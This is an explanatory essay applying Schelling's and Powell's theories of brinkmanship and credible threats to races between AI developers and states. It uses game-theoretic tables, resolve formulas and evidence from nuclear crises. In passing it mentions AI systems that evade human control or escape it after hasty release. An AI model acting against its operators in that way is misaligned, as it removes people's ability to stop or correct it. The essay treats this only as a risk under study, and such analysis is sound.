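# Credible escalation threats and deliberate risk-raising in AI development races

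## What an escalation threat in an AI race is

An AI race is a competition between developers, or between states, to be first to build much more capable AI systems. An escalation threat is a statement or act by which one competitor warns a rival that it will make a disaster more likely for both of them unless the rival yields. Most of the theory about these threats comes from economists and political scientists who studied strikes, price wars and, above all, nuclear weapons.

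Suppose a developer is about six months behind the leader and sees no way to catch up. It threatens to release its next model without the usual safety tests unless the leader slows down. Those tests check whether the model would evade human control or help someone make a biological weapon. If an untested model did either, the laggard's own staff, customers and country would suffer along with the leader, so the obvious reply is that the laggard will not carry out its threat.

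A threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would also harm the person making it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) gives the example of someone who threatens to blow up himself and his companion unless the companion closes the window. The companion will not believe him unless he has somehow left himself no choice. On Schelling's account, a laggard's threat depends on whether the leader believes it, not just on whether the laggard has less to lose. A driver with a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it, even though the driver making it has more to lose.

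### Threats, warnings, promises and assurances

Schelling used the word *threat* narrowly, to mean a declaration that, if the other side misbehaves, the threatener will do something it would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. The laggard's message fits this description if skipping the tests would only endanger it. But if skipping them would also save three months and keep its customers from leaving, the laggard has its own reasons to skip them when the leader presses on. Schelling suggested calling the message in that case a *warning*. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. An escalation threat can be either, and in an AI race the two are easily confused because cutting safety work usually saves time.

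A *promise* binds the speaker to do something that the other side wants. The leader might promise to share its safety research if the laggard keeps up its tests. Promises are needed wherever an agreement leaves someone with a reason to cheat, but they are hard to make convincing when no outside authority can enforce them. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, notes that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails.

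Every threat also contains an *assurance*, the promise that the harm will not follow if the rival complies. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behavior. In one of his examples, relentless pursuit alone will not bring spies forward; the pursuer also has to offer immunity. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, treat a credible threat and a credible assurance as requirements of successful coercion. In an AI race, the laggard has to persuade the leader that once the leader has slowed, the laggard will run its tests in full and will not use the extra months to overtake. The leader has no reason to slow if it expects the laggard to take shortcuts either way.

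Threats also differ in what they demand. *Deterrence* aims to keep a rival from starting something. A government might announce that it will drop its own limits on AI training if another government begins a training run above a certain size. *Compellence* aims to make a rival stop or undo something already under way, as the laggard's demand does. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguishes the two by timing and by who has to move first. Once a driver has parked across the road, the other driver must decide whether to collide. But if a driver finds the road already blocked and threatens to ram the parked car, he still has to do the ramming himself.

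Compellence therefore often starts with the threatener inflicting harm and continuing until the other side gives in, so the threatener must be able to bear the pressure itself. In an AI race, the laggard may have to start skipping tests before the leader believes its threat, which exposes everyone to added risk even if the leader later yields. Compellence also needs a deadline, as Slantchev notes. Without one, the leader can delay its answer and gain the time it wanted.

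The side making a deterrent threat can wait for its rival to act, but the rival may approach the forbidden line in steps too small to justify carrying out the threat. Schelling discusses this practice as "salami tactics". In an AI race, the rival could use them by making each training run slightly larger than the last.

### Raising risk on purpose and raising it by racing

A race to build artificial general intelligence (*AGI*), which usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, makes disaster more likely even when no competitor is threatening another. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the common explanation, which is that the emphasis on speed makes development and deployment less cautious and society less able to adapt. That risk is a by-product of racing, whereas a competitor that raises risk deliberately makes a shared disaster more likely because it expects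 the danger to make its rival yield.

One way to separate the two is to ask whether the developer would still act if its rival could not see the act. A developer that cuts its tests to ship sooner would still cut them, and would probably prefer to keep quiet about it. If it were cutting them to frighten the leader, it would have no reason to go ahead, because the leader would not know about the danger. Deliberate risk-raising is also conditional, so it should stop when the rival gives way.

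Outsiders have difficulty distinguishing a developer that is pressuring the leader from one that is merely in a hurry, because both test less and outsiders seldom know how much testing a company had planned. A company may also advertise its speed only to impress investors. A developer that is merely in a hurry may present its haste as pressure on the leader, while one that is applying pressure may tell regulators that it is only keeping up. Mixed motives are probably common. This confusion can hurt the developer making the threat, because a leader that mistakes the shortened tests for ordinary competition is likely to respond by going faster.

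### Three kinds of threat

Escalation threats in an AI race fall into three main kinds, according to what the competitor says it will do.

A developer or state in an AI race can threaten to speed up development or cut its safety work. A developer controls its own test schedule and release dates, and a state can spend heavily on a national project or waive the testing rules that bind its companies. The risk shared by all sides is mainly loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Misuse adds to the danger, since a model released in haste may give criminals or terrorists help that better safeguards would have blocked.

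It can threaten to attack or sabotage the rival's project, by breaking into its computers or, in the extreme case, destroying its data centers. This is mostly a threat for states. A company that attacked another company's systems would be committing a crime, and if the victim were abroad, it might draw its own government into the dispute. The main shared risk is war, since the victim could retaliate and the two governments could end up in a conflict neither planned.

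Parties to an agreement to slow down can also threaten to resume racing if the agreement fails. States could write this threat into a treaty, and developers could include it in a joint pledge. The race itself would then endanger everyone, through the risks of lost control, misuse and, between states, war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of whether states would race or pause, cites earlier work that lists great-power conflict and loss of control among the threats that a race makes worse. A threat to resume racing is often close to a plain warning, since a party whose rival has resumed racing may well want to race anyway.

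### Three games

How much a threat can achieve depends on what the competitors want. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, sorts the possibilities into a few standard games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios written as games, matches capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. Each cell in the tables gives A's payoff and then B's. Payoffs only rank the outcomes, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst.

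| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because racing gives A 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. In one scenario from *GT-HarmBench*, a defense minister is negotiating over autonomous weapons, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival country keeps to the limits.

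If the two sides play only once, a threat to race achieves nothing, because B already expects A to race and cannot believe that A will hold back if B does. If they play for many rounds, each side can make its restraint next year depend on the other's restraint this year, so a threat to resume racing can have an effect.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other, each hoping that the other will swerve.

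| Chicken | B gives way | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A crash is the worst outcome for both sides, so if one is certain to press on, the other does best to give way. An escalation threat is most useful in this situation. If A can convince B that it will press on whatever happens, B gives way and gets 2, while A gets 4. But B can try the same thing, and if both make it impossible for themselves to give way, they crash.

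In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A wants to hold back as long as B does, and would race only for fear that B will. The threat "if you race, I will race" is credible, since A gets 2 by racing when B races and only 1 by holding back, but B did not want to race alone anyway. Repeating the threat too insistently can make B think that A is about to race regardless, in which case B will race as well and both end up with 2. The main things the parties lack are assurance and a way to check on each other.

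Writers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. The usual argument for racing treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* describes this argument and disputes it, saying that racing increases several risks, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring less benefit than its supporters think. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* discusses work by Katzke and Futerman, who call the race a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

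Which game a competitor is playing depends on whether it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, and whether it would rather join a race than let its rival race unopposed. In a prisoner's dilemma, it prefers to race in both cases. In chicken, it prefers racing alone to mutual restraint, but would rather lose than have both sides race. In a stag hunt, it prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but would not let a rival race unopposed. These preferences depend largely on how likely and how bad each side thinks a shared disaster would be, and the two sides may disagree. A government that believes it is playing chicken may threaten a government that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless.

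### Why an empty threat fails

The tables treat both sides as choosing at the same moment, but a threat usually unfolds in steps. The laggard makes the threat, the leader decides whether to slow, and only then does the laggard decide whether to carry it out. Working backward from the last step gives the predicted outcome. In Slantchev's small crisis game, winning is worth 1, backing down −1 and disaster −5. The same payoffs can be used for the laggard and the leader.

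Suppose the leader has ignored the demand. The laggard can skip the tests, which for simplicity is assumed to cause the disaster and gives it −5, or it can back down and take −1, so it backs down. As Schelling pointed out, a threat that has failed to deter has already lost its purpose, so the laggard gains nothing by following through. The leader can predict this. It gets 1 if it carries on and the laggard backs down, and −1 if it slows down, so it carries on. A worse disaster would not help the laggard in this game, because it would only give the laggard a stronger reason to back down.

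Working backward also shows when a threat succeeds. Slantchev gives a stylized version of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which the United States discovers Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockades the island. The Soviet Union then chooses whether to run the blockade. If it did, doing nothing would be so bad for the United States that it would rather fight. The Soviet Union foresees this, so it does not run the blockade.

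A laggard might be in a similar position if skipping the tests gave it a fair chance of catching up. Suppose the leader refuses to slow down, and skipping the tests is then worth −0.5 to the laggard, counting both the danger and the gain, and −2 to the leader. The laggard would skip them, because it would get −1 by running them, and the leader would rather slow down and take −1 than face −2. But the gain that makes the threat credible may also tempt the laggard to skip its tests after the leader has slowed, and a leader that expects this has little to gain from slowing.

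For cases where a party would only lose by carrying out its threat, Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead of disaster itself. The party starts a process that might end in disaster and leaves part of the outcome to chance.

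## How a threat to risk disaster for everyone can be believed

A laggard that would rather back down than cause a disaster cannot frighten the leader by threatening one. Making the threat vaguer, by saying only that it *may* skip its safety tests if the leader presses on, does not help by itself. Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* that someone who says he may act admits that the choice is still his, so the other side will expect him not to hurt himself. If he then does nothing, he confirms that expectation.

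A vague threat can work, however, if the threatener does not fully control what happens next. Schelling called this the *threat that leaves something to chance*. In his main example, the United States and the Soviet Union put their nuclear forces on alert as tension rises in a crisis, and a false alarm, a mechanical failure or somebody's panic becomes more likely to start a war that neither government wants. Even if Soviet leaders felt sure that no American president would deliberately start an all-out war in response to a minor provocation, they would still have a reason to avoid the provocation, because it could lead to war without anyone choosing it.

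For a threat to risk disaster for everyone to be believed, the danger has to be real. If one person in a rowing boat tells another to row or he will drown them both, the other will not believe him. He makes more of an impression if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over. A government also cannot raise the risk of war by announcing that it was 2 percent ready to fight yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure that the situation is under control.

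Schelling also imagined an ideal device for making such threats, a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and with a small, known probability it sets off total war. The owner cannot switch the box off until the enemy has met his demands. The probability has to be small because the enemy needs time to comply, and the box might go off first. In a similar example, the risk of disaster is 1 percent for each week the enemy holds out. The total risk reaches almost 10 percent over ten weeks, so anyone who makes this threat needs an answer fairly soon.

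The risk must also come in degrees. Schelling describes a driver who tries to coerce a hitchhiker by driving dangerously fast. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid at sixty, the driver would have nothing to threaten with. He needs a speed that is somewhat dangerous but that he can bear while the hitchhiker decides. A threat must carry enough risk to move the other side, but not so much that the risk outweighs what the threatener can hope to gain. Sometimes no level of risk meets both conditions.

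Threatening a risk of disaster has a clear advantage over threatening certain disaster because the threatener can survive a misjudgment. If the enemy ignores a one-in-twenty chance of war, both sides still have a 95% chance of avoiding it. But avoiding war would not show that the risk was small, any more than surviving one round of Russian roulette would.

### Powell's model of brinkmanship

If two people in a boat can each threaten to rock it, and both would drown if it capsized, it is not obvious why either should get his way. Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) examines this problem for two countries that can each destroy the other. It describes brinkmanship as a contest in which each side decides how much risk it will accept before it gives way.

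In his model, the longer a crisis lasts, the more likely it is to have gone out of control, and *p*(*t*) is the probability that it has done so by time *t*. Each state chooses only how long to hold on. If one state is willing to hold on until *t*₁ and the other until a later time *t*₂, the crisis ends either in disaster before *t*₁ or with the first state giving way at *t*₁. Both states have then run a risk of *p*(*t*₁). Neither can change how fast the risk rises, so choosing how long to hold on means choosing how much risk to accept.

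In a hypothetical contest, two AI developers cut safety work to make each other slow down, and together they add one percentage point to the chance of disaster each month. One is willing to continue for four months and the other for nine. After four months, there is a 4 percent chance that disaster has struck both. If it hasn't, the first developer gives way and the second wins.

Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the two sides bid risk instead of money. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run only as much risk as the lower bidder offered, because the contest stops when the lower bidder drops out. The loser has then risked disaster for no gain, so a side that expects to lose does better not to bid at all.

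### How much risk a competitor will accept

Resolve is the highest risk of disaster that a competitor will run in order to prevail. It depends on the value of prevailing (*W*), of yielding (*Q*) and of disaster (*X*). A competitor that runs a risk *r* and is then sure to prevail gets *W* with probability 1 − *r* and *X* with probability *r*. It is indifferent between running that risk and yielding when

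(1 − *r*)*W* + *rX* = *Q*.

Solving for *r* gives its resolve:

*R* = (*W* − *Q*) / (*W* − *X*).

Powell uses the same formula but writes the results of yielding and disaster as costs. Resolve is what the competitor gains by prevailing instead of yielding, divided by what it loses if disaster strikes when it would otherwise have prevailed. Resolve therefore rises when winning matters more or yielding hurts more, and falls when disaster would be worse.

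The numbers in the following table are illustrative. All three developers value winning the race equally, but they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be or in what they would get by yielding.

| Developer | Prevail (*W*) | Yield (*Q*) | Disaster (*X*) | Resolve (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears disaster greatly | 100 | 40 | −900 | 6% |
| Fears disaster less | 100 | 40 | −100 | 30% |
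| Fears disaster greatly, but can yield on good terms | 100 | 80 | −900 | 2% |

Both developers want to win equally badly, but the one that fears disaster less is willing to run five times the risk. In a contest between them, the more fearful developer drops out first, so the less fearful one has the bargaining advantage, whether or not its lack of worry is reasonable. Better terms for whoever yields reduce resolve (last row), because they make winning less of an improvement over yielding.

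The formula also shows that the laggard in the small crisis game could credibly threaten a risk of disaster, even though it could not credibly threaten certain disaster. Winning was worth 1 to the laggard, backing down −1 and disaster −5, so its resolve is 2/6, or about 33 percent. It would back down rather than choose certain disaster, but it would accept a one-in-four chance of disaster if it were sure to win otherwise.

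A competitor can also be unworried because it thinks disaster is unlikely. The two states in Powell's model agree on how fast the risk is rising, but AI developers may not. Suppose one developer thinks cutting tests adds 1 percentage point of risk a month, another thinks it adds 0.1, and both have a resolve of 6 percent. The first would give way after six months and the second after sixty, so optimism about safety has the same effect as indifference to disaster. If the first developer's estimate is right, the second will have run a 6 percent risk by the time its rival gives way, while believing the risk was 0.6 percent.

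### When brinkmanship leads to a crisis

Powell finds that no crisis occurs if everyone knows which side has more resolve. The less resolute side knows it will be outlasted, so it gives way at once rather than run some risk for nothing and give way later. The sides only need to know whose resolve is greater, not each other's exact resolve. In the AI example, the developer with 6 percent would yield to the one with 30 percent before either had cut a single test. A threat can therefore succeed without any visible rise in danger, and outsiders may never learn that anyone made it.

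Crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. Each holds on, hoping the other will give way, and learns over time that the other is more resolute than it had thought. Holding on a little longer raises both the chance that the other side gives way first and the chance of disaster. Each side gives way when the added danger outweighs the added chance of winning.

A side usually stops raising the risk well before it reaches the limit of its resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent would accept a 10 percent risk of disaster if that guaranteed victory. But it runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because going slightly higher would make victory only somewhat more likely. The figures are illustrative and do not estimate the risk in any real crisis.

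Two rival states run little risk when one is confident that the other has little resolve. The risk rises as that state becomes less sure which of them is tougher, and falls again once its rival is clearly tougher. By this reasoning, two AI developers with similar fears and stakes could be more dangerous to each other than a cautious developer and a reckless one. The cautious developer would probably give in early, although everyone would then depend on what the reckless one did with its victory.

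A state presses harder if its rival thinks it is resolute, and less hard if it thinks its rival is resolute. In Powell's model, a state does better the more resolute its rival believes it to be. An AI developer that takes the danger seriously thus has a reason to hide its fear during a standoff, and one that has published long warnings about AI disaster may already have led its rivals to expect it to give way early. A developer can also pretend not to care about the danger. Because this is easy to do, rivals should give its claims of indifference less weight than its actions.

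Powell cites a result by the economist Barry Nalebuff that when risk rises faster, both sides drop out sooner, so the total risk they run stays the same. For AI developers, this would hold only if they noticed that the danger was growing faster. A developer that did not notice would keep to its old schedule and run more risk than it intended.

### Whether the theory assumes reckless leaders

Some critics think brinkmanship theory predicts leaders eager to run risks, and that real leaders are too cautious to fit it. Richard Betts, who studied nuclear crises, called the strategy a "risk-maximizing approach". The historian Marc Trachtenberg also took the theory to predict that leaders would be keen to outdo each other in taking risks.

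Powell replies that the theory does not predict this. The states in his model dislike every increase in risk and accept it only because yielding looks worse, so a leader who raises the danger reluctantly, and only a little, is behaving as the model predicts. Powell adds that the critics' findings mostly agree with the model, including Trachtenberg's conclusion that American officials in the Cuban missile crisis accepted some risk of war and used it to influence Soviet choices. The gap between a resolve of 10 percent and an actual risk of 1.5 percent supports his reply, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because cautious behavior fits both brinkmanship and a wish to avoid war.

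A more serious objection concerns whether events can get out of control. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5*, a discussion among scholars of international security, points out that the threat that leaves something to chance rests on the assumption that inadvertent war is a strong possibility. If leaders could always stop in time, a rival who knew this would not be frightened. Powell grants that Schelling offered no systematic evidence for this assumption, but he thinks later research on accidents and on the command of nuclear forces has done much to supply it.

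### When the risk depends on how long a conflict lasts

The states in Powell's 2003 model cannot change how quickly the danger builds. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) lets them affect it, by assuming that bringing more military power to a conflict raises the risk of nuclear escalation. A challenger then uses less force when the defender is likely to be the more resolute side. A sharper trade-off between power and risk makes intense conflict less likely but less violent conflict more likely.

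*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) argues that more force can also reduce the risk, because it can end a war sooner. In the model, a defender first decides how heavily to arm, which sets its chance of winning a conventional war. A challenger then decides whether to try to take something that both sides want. If the challenger tries, the defender either concedes or fights. A war can end in a conventional victory for one side or in an accidental nuclear exchange.

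At each moment of the war, a nuclear exchange occurs at a rate *n*, and a conventional victory occurs at a rate α/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where α is a constant. The rate of conventional victory is lowest when *p* is one half, so evenly matched sides fight the longest. The chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is *n* multiplied by the war's expected length. If, for illustration, we set α to 1 and *n* to 0.01, that chance is about 0.25 percent when the sides are equal and 0.09 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning.

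To deter the challenger, the defender must be strong enough that it would rather fight than give way, and strong enough that the challenger would rather not fight. Each requirement sets a minimum for *p*:

- the defender is willing to fight if *p* ≥ 1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*)
- the challenger stays out if *p* ≥ α*v*/(*c* + *nN*)

Here *v* is the value of the prize, *c* is the cost of fighting per unit of time and *N* is the loss from a nuclear exchange. Each side has its own values for all three. A higher nuclear risk *n* makes war worse for both sides, so the challenger is easier to scare off, but the defender needs better odds before it will fight.

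The table applies these formulas to two sides with the same values, using illustrative numbers. Both sides have *c* = 2 and *N* = 100, and α is 1. The prize is worth 1 when the stakes are low and 1.5 when they are high. The nuclear risk *n* is either zero or 0.01.

| Situation | *p* at which the defender will fight | *p* at which the challenger stays out | *p* needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
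| Low stakes, no nuclear risk | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Low stakes, nuclear risk | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| High stakes, no nuclear risk | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| High stakes, nuclear risk | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the stakes are high, the nuclear risk can let the defender deter the challenger with weaker forces. When the stakes are low, the risk makes the challenger doubt that the defender would fight. The defender may then decide that the extra arms it would need are not worth their cost and let the challenger take the prize. Schram suggests that nuclear risk helped the West protect West Germany but would have made it harder for the United States to stay willing to fight in Vietnam.

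A government that threatens to resume an AI race if its rival breaks an agreement is in a similar position to Schram's defender. A more dangerous race would give the rival more to lose by provoking it, but would also make the government less willing to resume it. The rival may expect the government to overlook a small violation.

Schram's point about time is also relevant to AI races, since two evenly matched developers might continue a dangerous contest for longer than two unequal ones. But while sending more troops to win a war quickly may reduce the total risk, a developer that tries to win a race quickly may have to skip safety work. Schram does not model cases in which rapid decisions or a larger first strike make escalation more likely, leaving them to future research.

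### Why an AI developer's threat may be believed but not its assurance

Shortening its tests saves a laggard time, so the leader may readily believe a threat to shorten them. For the same reason, the leader may doubt that the laggard would run the tests in full once the leader had slowed down.

The more fearful developer's payoffs can show how much damage this doubt does. Suppose this developer is the leader, and that the laggard would create a 10 percent chance of disaster by shortening its tests.

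- If the leader refuses to slow down and the laggard cuts its tests, the leader gets 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0.
- If the leader slows down and the laggard keeps its word, the leader gets 40.
- If the leader slows down and the laggard cuts its tests anyway, the leader gets 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 900 = −54.

With these numbers, the leader does better by yielding only if it thinks the chance that the laggard will cheat is below 40/94, or about 43 percent. In practice it would probably need to trust the laggard more than that, because a laggard that cheats might also overtake it, and the example leaves out that loss.

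The leader's decision therefore depends on how much its choice would change the risk. A laggard can make the race extremely dangerous and still have no bargaining power if the danger would be the same whatever the leader does. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling describes warning one of his children that bad behavior would make him angry. The warning lost its force when another child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already."

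Doubt about the assurance can make the rival do more of what the threatener wanted to stop. Schelling notes in his writing on surprise attack that an enemy who expects to be attacked anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike sooner. A leader that expects the laggard to cut its tests whatever happens has a similar reason to hurry, since finishing first may be its only protection.

The assurance is hardest to give when the threatener wants its rival to undo something or to keep up a change for a long time. Schelling observes that someone who demands a one-mile retreat cannot easily prove that he will not demand a second mile, unless he has a long record of keeping his word. If compliance takes time, the threatener may need a pledge or a hostage, or the ability to resume the pressure. For example, if the leader in an AI race had to slow its project for a year, it would have to trust the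 laggard's testing for the whole year, unless the laggard had found a way to bind itself to stop as well as to start.

A threat to resume racing comes with a more believable promise of restraint, because a government that has kept to an agreed limit on AI training shows every month that it will hold back as long as its rival does. Threats of sabotage have the opposite weakness to threats to cut safety work. A rival may doubt that a state would attack its data centers, because an attack could lead to retaliation. But a state that wanted only to stop a dangerous project would have little reason to attack once the project had stopped.

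### Whether AI risk can be raised and lowered in steps

AI development contains the element of chance that Schelling's argument requires. A developer that releases a poorly tested model can risk a disaster without deciding to cause one, because nobody can be sure how the model will behave. The argument also requires that the developer be able to raise the risk gradually, let its rival see the increase, and lower the risk again when the rival yields. AI developers may find each of these steps harder than governments did in a nuclear crisis.

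A developer can cut its safety work in stages by shortening a test, then dropping it, then releasing a model with fewer safeguards. It is much less clear that the risk rises in similar stages. Several shortcuts might do no harm, and the next might lead to the release of a model that can escape human control. Even if the risk did rise smoothly, nobody could measure it well enough to tell a 2 percent danger from a 7 percent one.

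Poor measurement creates another problem because each side acts on its own estimate. If a laggard believes a shortcut adds 5 percentage points of risk and the leader believes it adds half a point, the laggard sees ten times as much added risk in its own threat as the leader does. The tactic therefore suits developers that think AI is less dangerous than their rivals do. The developer that fears AI most has the strongest reason to want everyone to slow down, but it would also be the most reluctant to carry out the threat.

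The rival must also be able to see what the developer has done. Governments can often observe troop movements or a naval blockade, but a developer does most of its safety testing in private. The leader may not learn that the laggard has dropped a test, or may assume that the laggard was short of time. The laggard could announce that it dropped the test, but that would alarm its customers and regulators. The announcement could also be false, so the leader might want an outside auditor to confirm that the laggard had made its models less safe, though few auditors would probably accept that job.

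Some risk-raising acts are easier to reverse than others. A developer can still run tests it skipped on an unreleased model, and it can stop a training run early. But once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot recall them because anyone may have copied them. Advances made during a hurried project also remain after the project slows down. Schelling holds that a compellent act must be one the threatener can stop or reverse when the other side complies, since otherwise the other side has no reason to comply. By that standard, releasing a dangerous model to the public is close to useless as pressure on a rival, even if it is frightening.

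The harm from an AI model may also come long after the act that caused it. In Powell's model, the danger ends when one side yields. But if a laggard releases an unsafe AI model in March and the leader yields in April, criminals could still use the AI model to cause a disaster in December. The leader has less reason to yield if part of the danger will remain, and neither side can tell from the absence of a disaster by April how much risk it has already taken on.

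The theory fits AI better when the shared risk is war between states. Governments can move forces or raise alert levels in ways that a rival can see, and can usually reverse those steps once the dispute is settled. A standoff over an AI project could therefore follow Schelling's argument quite closely, though those governments might be unable to use the danger of the AI systems themselves in the same way.

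## What nuclear crises and simulated crises show

Nuclear crises are a test of the theory because both sides faced a disaster that neither wanted. The crises support it only in part. The danger of war clearly weighed on leaders, but few raised it on purpose, and most explicit threats failed.

### The Cuban missile crisis

Slantchev calls the Cuban missile crisis arguably the most dangerous confrontation between nuclear powers during the Cold War. On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane spotted Soviet missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President John F. Kennedy learned of them two days later, and the first phase of the crisis took place in secret, according to The New York Review of Books. On October 22 he told the public, demanded that the Soviet Union remove its offensive missiles, and announced a naval "quarantine" of the island. He avoided the word "blockade" because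 a blockade would have been an act of war, according to Prologue Magazine.

Kennedy was trying to compel the Soviets to remove their missiles, since the sites were already going up. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* points out that he did not say in public what would happen if Soviet ships challenged the quarantine or if the missiles stayed. He did not need to threaten nuclear war outright, because once American warships were stopping traffic to Cuba, somebody might open fire, and neither government could be sure how far the fighting would go.

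*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) describes several events during the Cuban Missile Crisis that were outside Kennedy's and Khrushchev's control. A confused American pilot flew a U-2 into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that took off to intercept it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because that was standard procedure during an alert. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars, hastily turned to face south, gave several false warnings of missiles.

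On October 28 the Soviet Union publicly promised to withdraw its missiles, and the United States appeared to promise not to invade Cuba. The president's brother, Robert Kennedy, also privately assured the Soviets that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Commentary's *The Missiles of October* discusses this episode. The two governments kept arguing for some weeks about Soviet bombers in Cuba and about inspections.

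Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, backed down in the Cuban missile crisis after Kennedy raised the risk of war, but he also received American concessions. The usual explanation is that he was less willing than Kennedy to bear the risk. The concessions, however, made backing down more acceptable and so lowered the risk he had reason to accept by holding out. The crisis therefore doesn't show whether he would have yielded to the danger alone. His resolve is also hard to measure independently of the outcome. If the only evidence that he was less resolute is that he backed down, the theory that the less resolute side yields did not predict the outcome.

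Historians have also asked how much, if at all, American nuclear superiority affected the Cuban missile crisis. Trachtenberg (1985), in *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis*, concludes that the nuclear balance mattered and that nuclear forces can carry political weight, but he thinks this reveals little about basic questions of policy.

Despite their nuclear superiority, American officials did not feel safe. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) traces the reasoning of key members of the committee that advised Kennedy, and finds that the possibility of Soviet nuclear retaliation was crucial to American choices. The risk of nuclear war that Kennedy's government used to pressure the Soviets also limited what it was willing to do itself.

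### Whether nuclear threats succeed

Statistical studies of crises have produced conflicting findings on whether nuclear weapons help a state get its way. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal is more likely to win a nuclear crisis. His reasoning fits the formula for resolve. A state that can destroy many of its enemy's weapons before they are launched will suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a higher risk of one.

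The *Standoffs* chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) reaches the opposite conclusion. It covers 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more states demanded a change from another and threatened force. Because some threats were joint, these episodes make up 242 pairs of challenger and target. About 50 of the challengers had nuclear weapons. A threat counts as a success only if the target met all the demands and the challenger did not have to use force.

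| | Challenger with nuclear weapons | Challenger without |
|---|---|---|
| Threats that succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Estimated chance of success, other factors held equal | 29% | 41% |
| Same estimate, for targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Challengers that made a show of force | 78% | 74% |

The estimates in the second row adjust for conventional military strength, what was at stake and whether the challenger had signaled its resolve. The chapter finds no sign that nuclear weapons make threats more effective. It also does not show that they make threats less effective, because the difference between the estimates is not statistically significant. The result is the same when Sechser and Fuhrmann count warheads, compare the two sides' arsenals or use looser definitions of success.

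Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of cases. Kroenig used a database of international crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann say that about 85 percent of those crises contain no coercive threat. One of their examples is the 1964 Congo hostage crisis, when Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue civilians. The database records an American victory and a Soviet defeat because the Soviets had denounced the rescue. But the United States had not threatened the Soviet Union, which had conceded nothing.

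The two sides also measure success differently. Many studies count the Gulf War of 1991 as a win for the United States because the US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Sechser and Fuhrmann count the coalition's threat as a failure because Iraq rejected the demand to leave and the coalition had to fight. Their measure is better for judging escalation threats, which are meant to make a rival yield before disaster strikes.

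Both findings could still be true, because the studies examine different questions. Kroenig compares better-armed with worse-armed states in nuclear crises, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mostly compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones. The better-armed side might do well in disputes generally even if its explicit demands seldom work.

Neither study is a clean test of threats to risk a disaster for everyone. Most of the targets in *Standoffs* had no nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed the challenger in return. The chapter lists only seven threats by one nuclear-armed state against another. Three succeeded: the Soviet Union's against Britain in 1956, and the United States' against the Soviet Union in 1962 and 1970. That is a higher rate than 20 percent, but seven cases are far too few to support a conclusion. Sechser and Fuhrmann also consider the effect of nuclear weapons ambiguous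 in 1956 and 1962, and find no nuclear threat in 1970.

They have better support for their claim that leaders seldom raise the risk of nuclear war to get their way. They find significant nuclear brinkmanship in just two of the crises in which a nuclear-armed challenger failed, one between the Soviet Union and China in 1969 and the other between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. They think leaders would rather lose a dispute than give up control of events.

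One objection is that the most effective threats may be missing from the data. In Powell's model, a side that knows it will be outlasted gives way before any crisis begins. States might also save their nuclear-backed threats for the hardest disputes, which would make their success rate look low. Sechser and Fuhrmann found little sign of this. Demands over territory or leadership, which usually matter most to the target, made up 51 percent of the demands by nuclear-armed challengers and 72 percent of those by other challengers. A statistical model that also estimated when states make threats did not change the result. Still, no data set can include a demand that a government never had to make because its rival anticipated the outcome and gave way.

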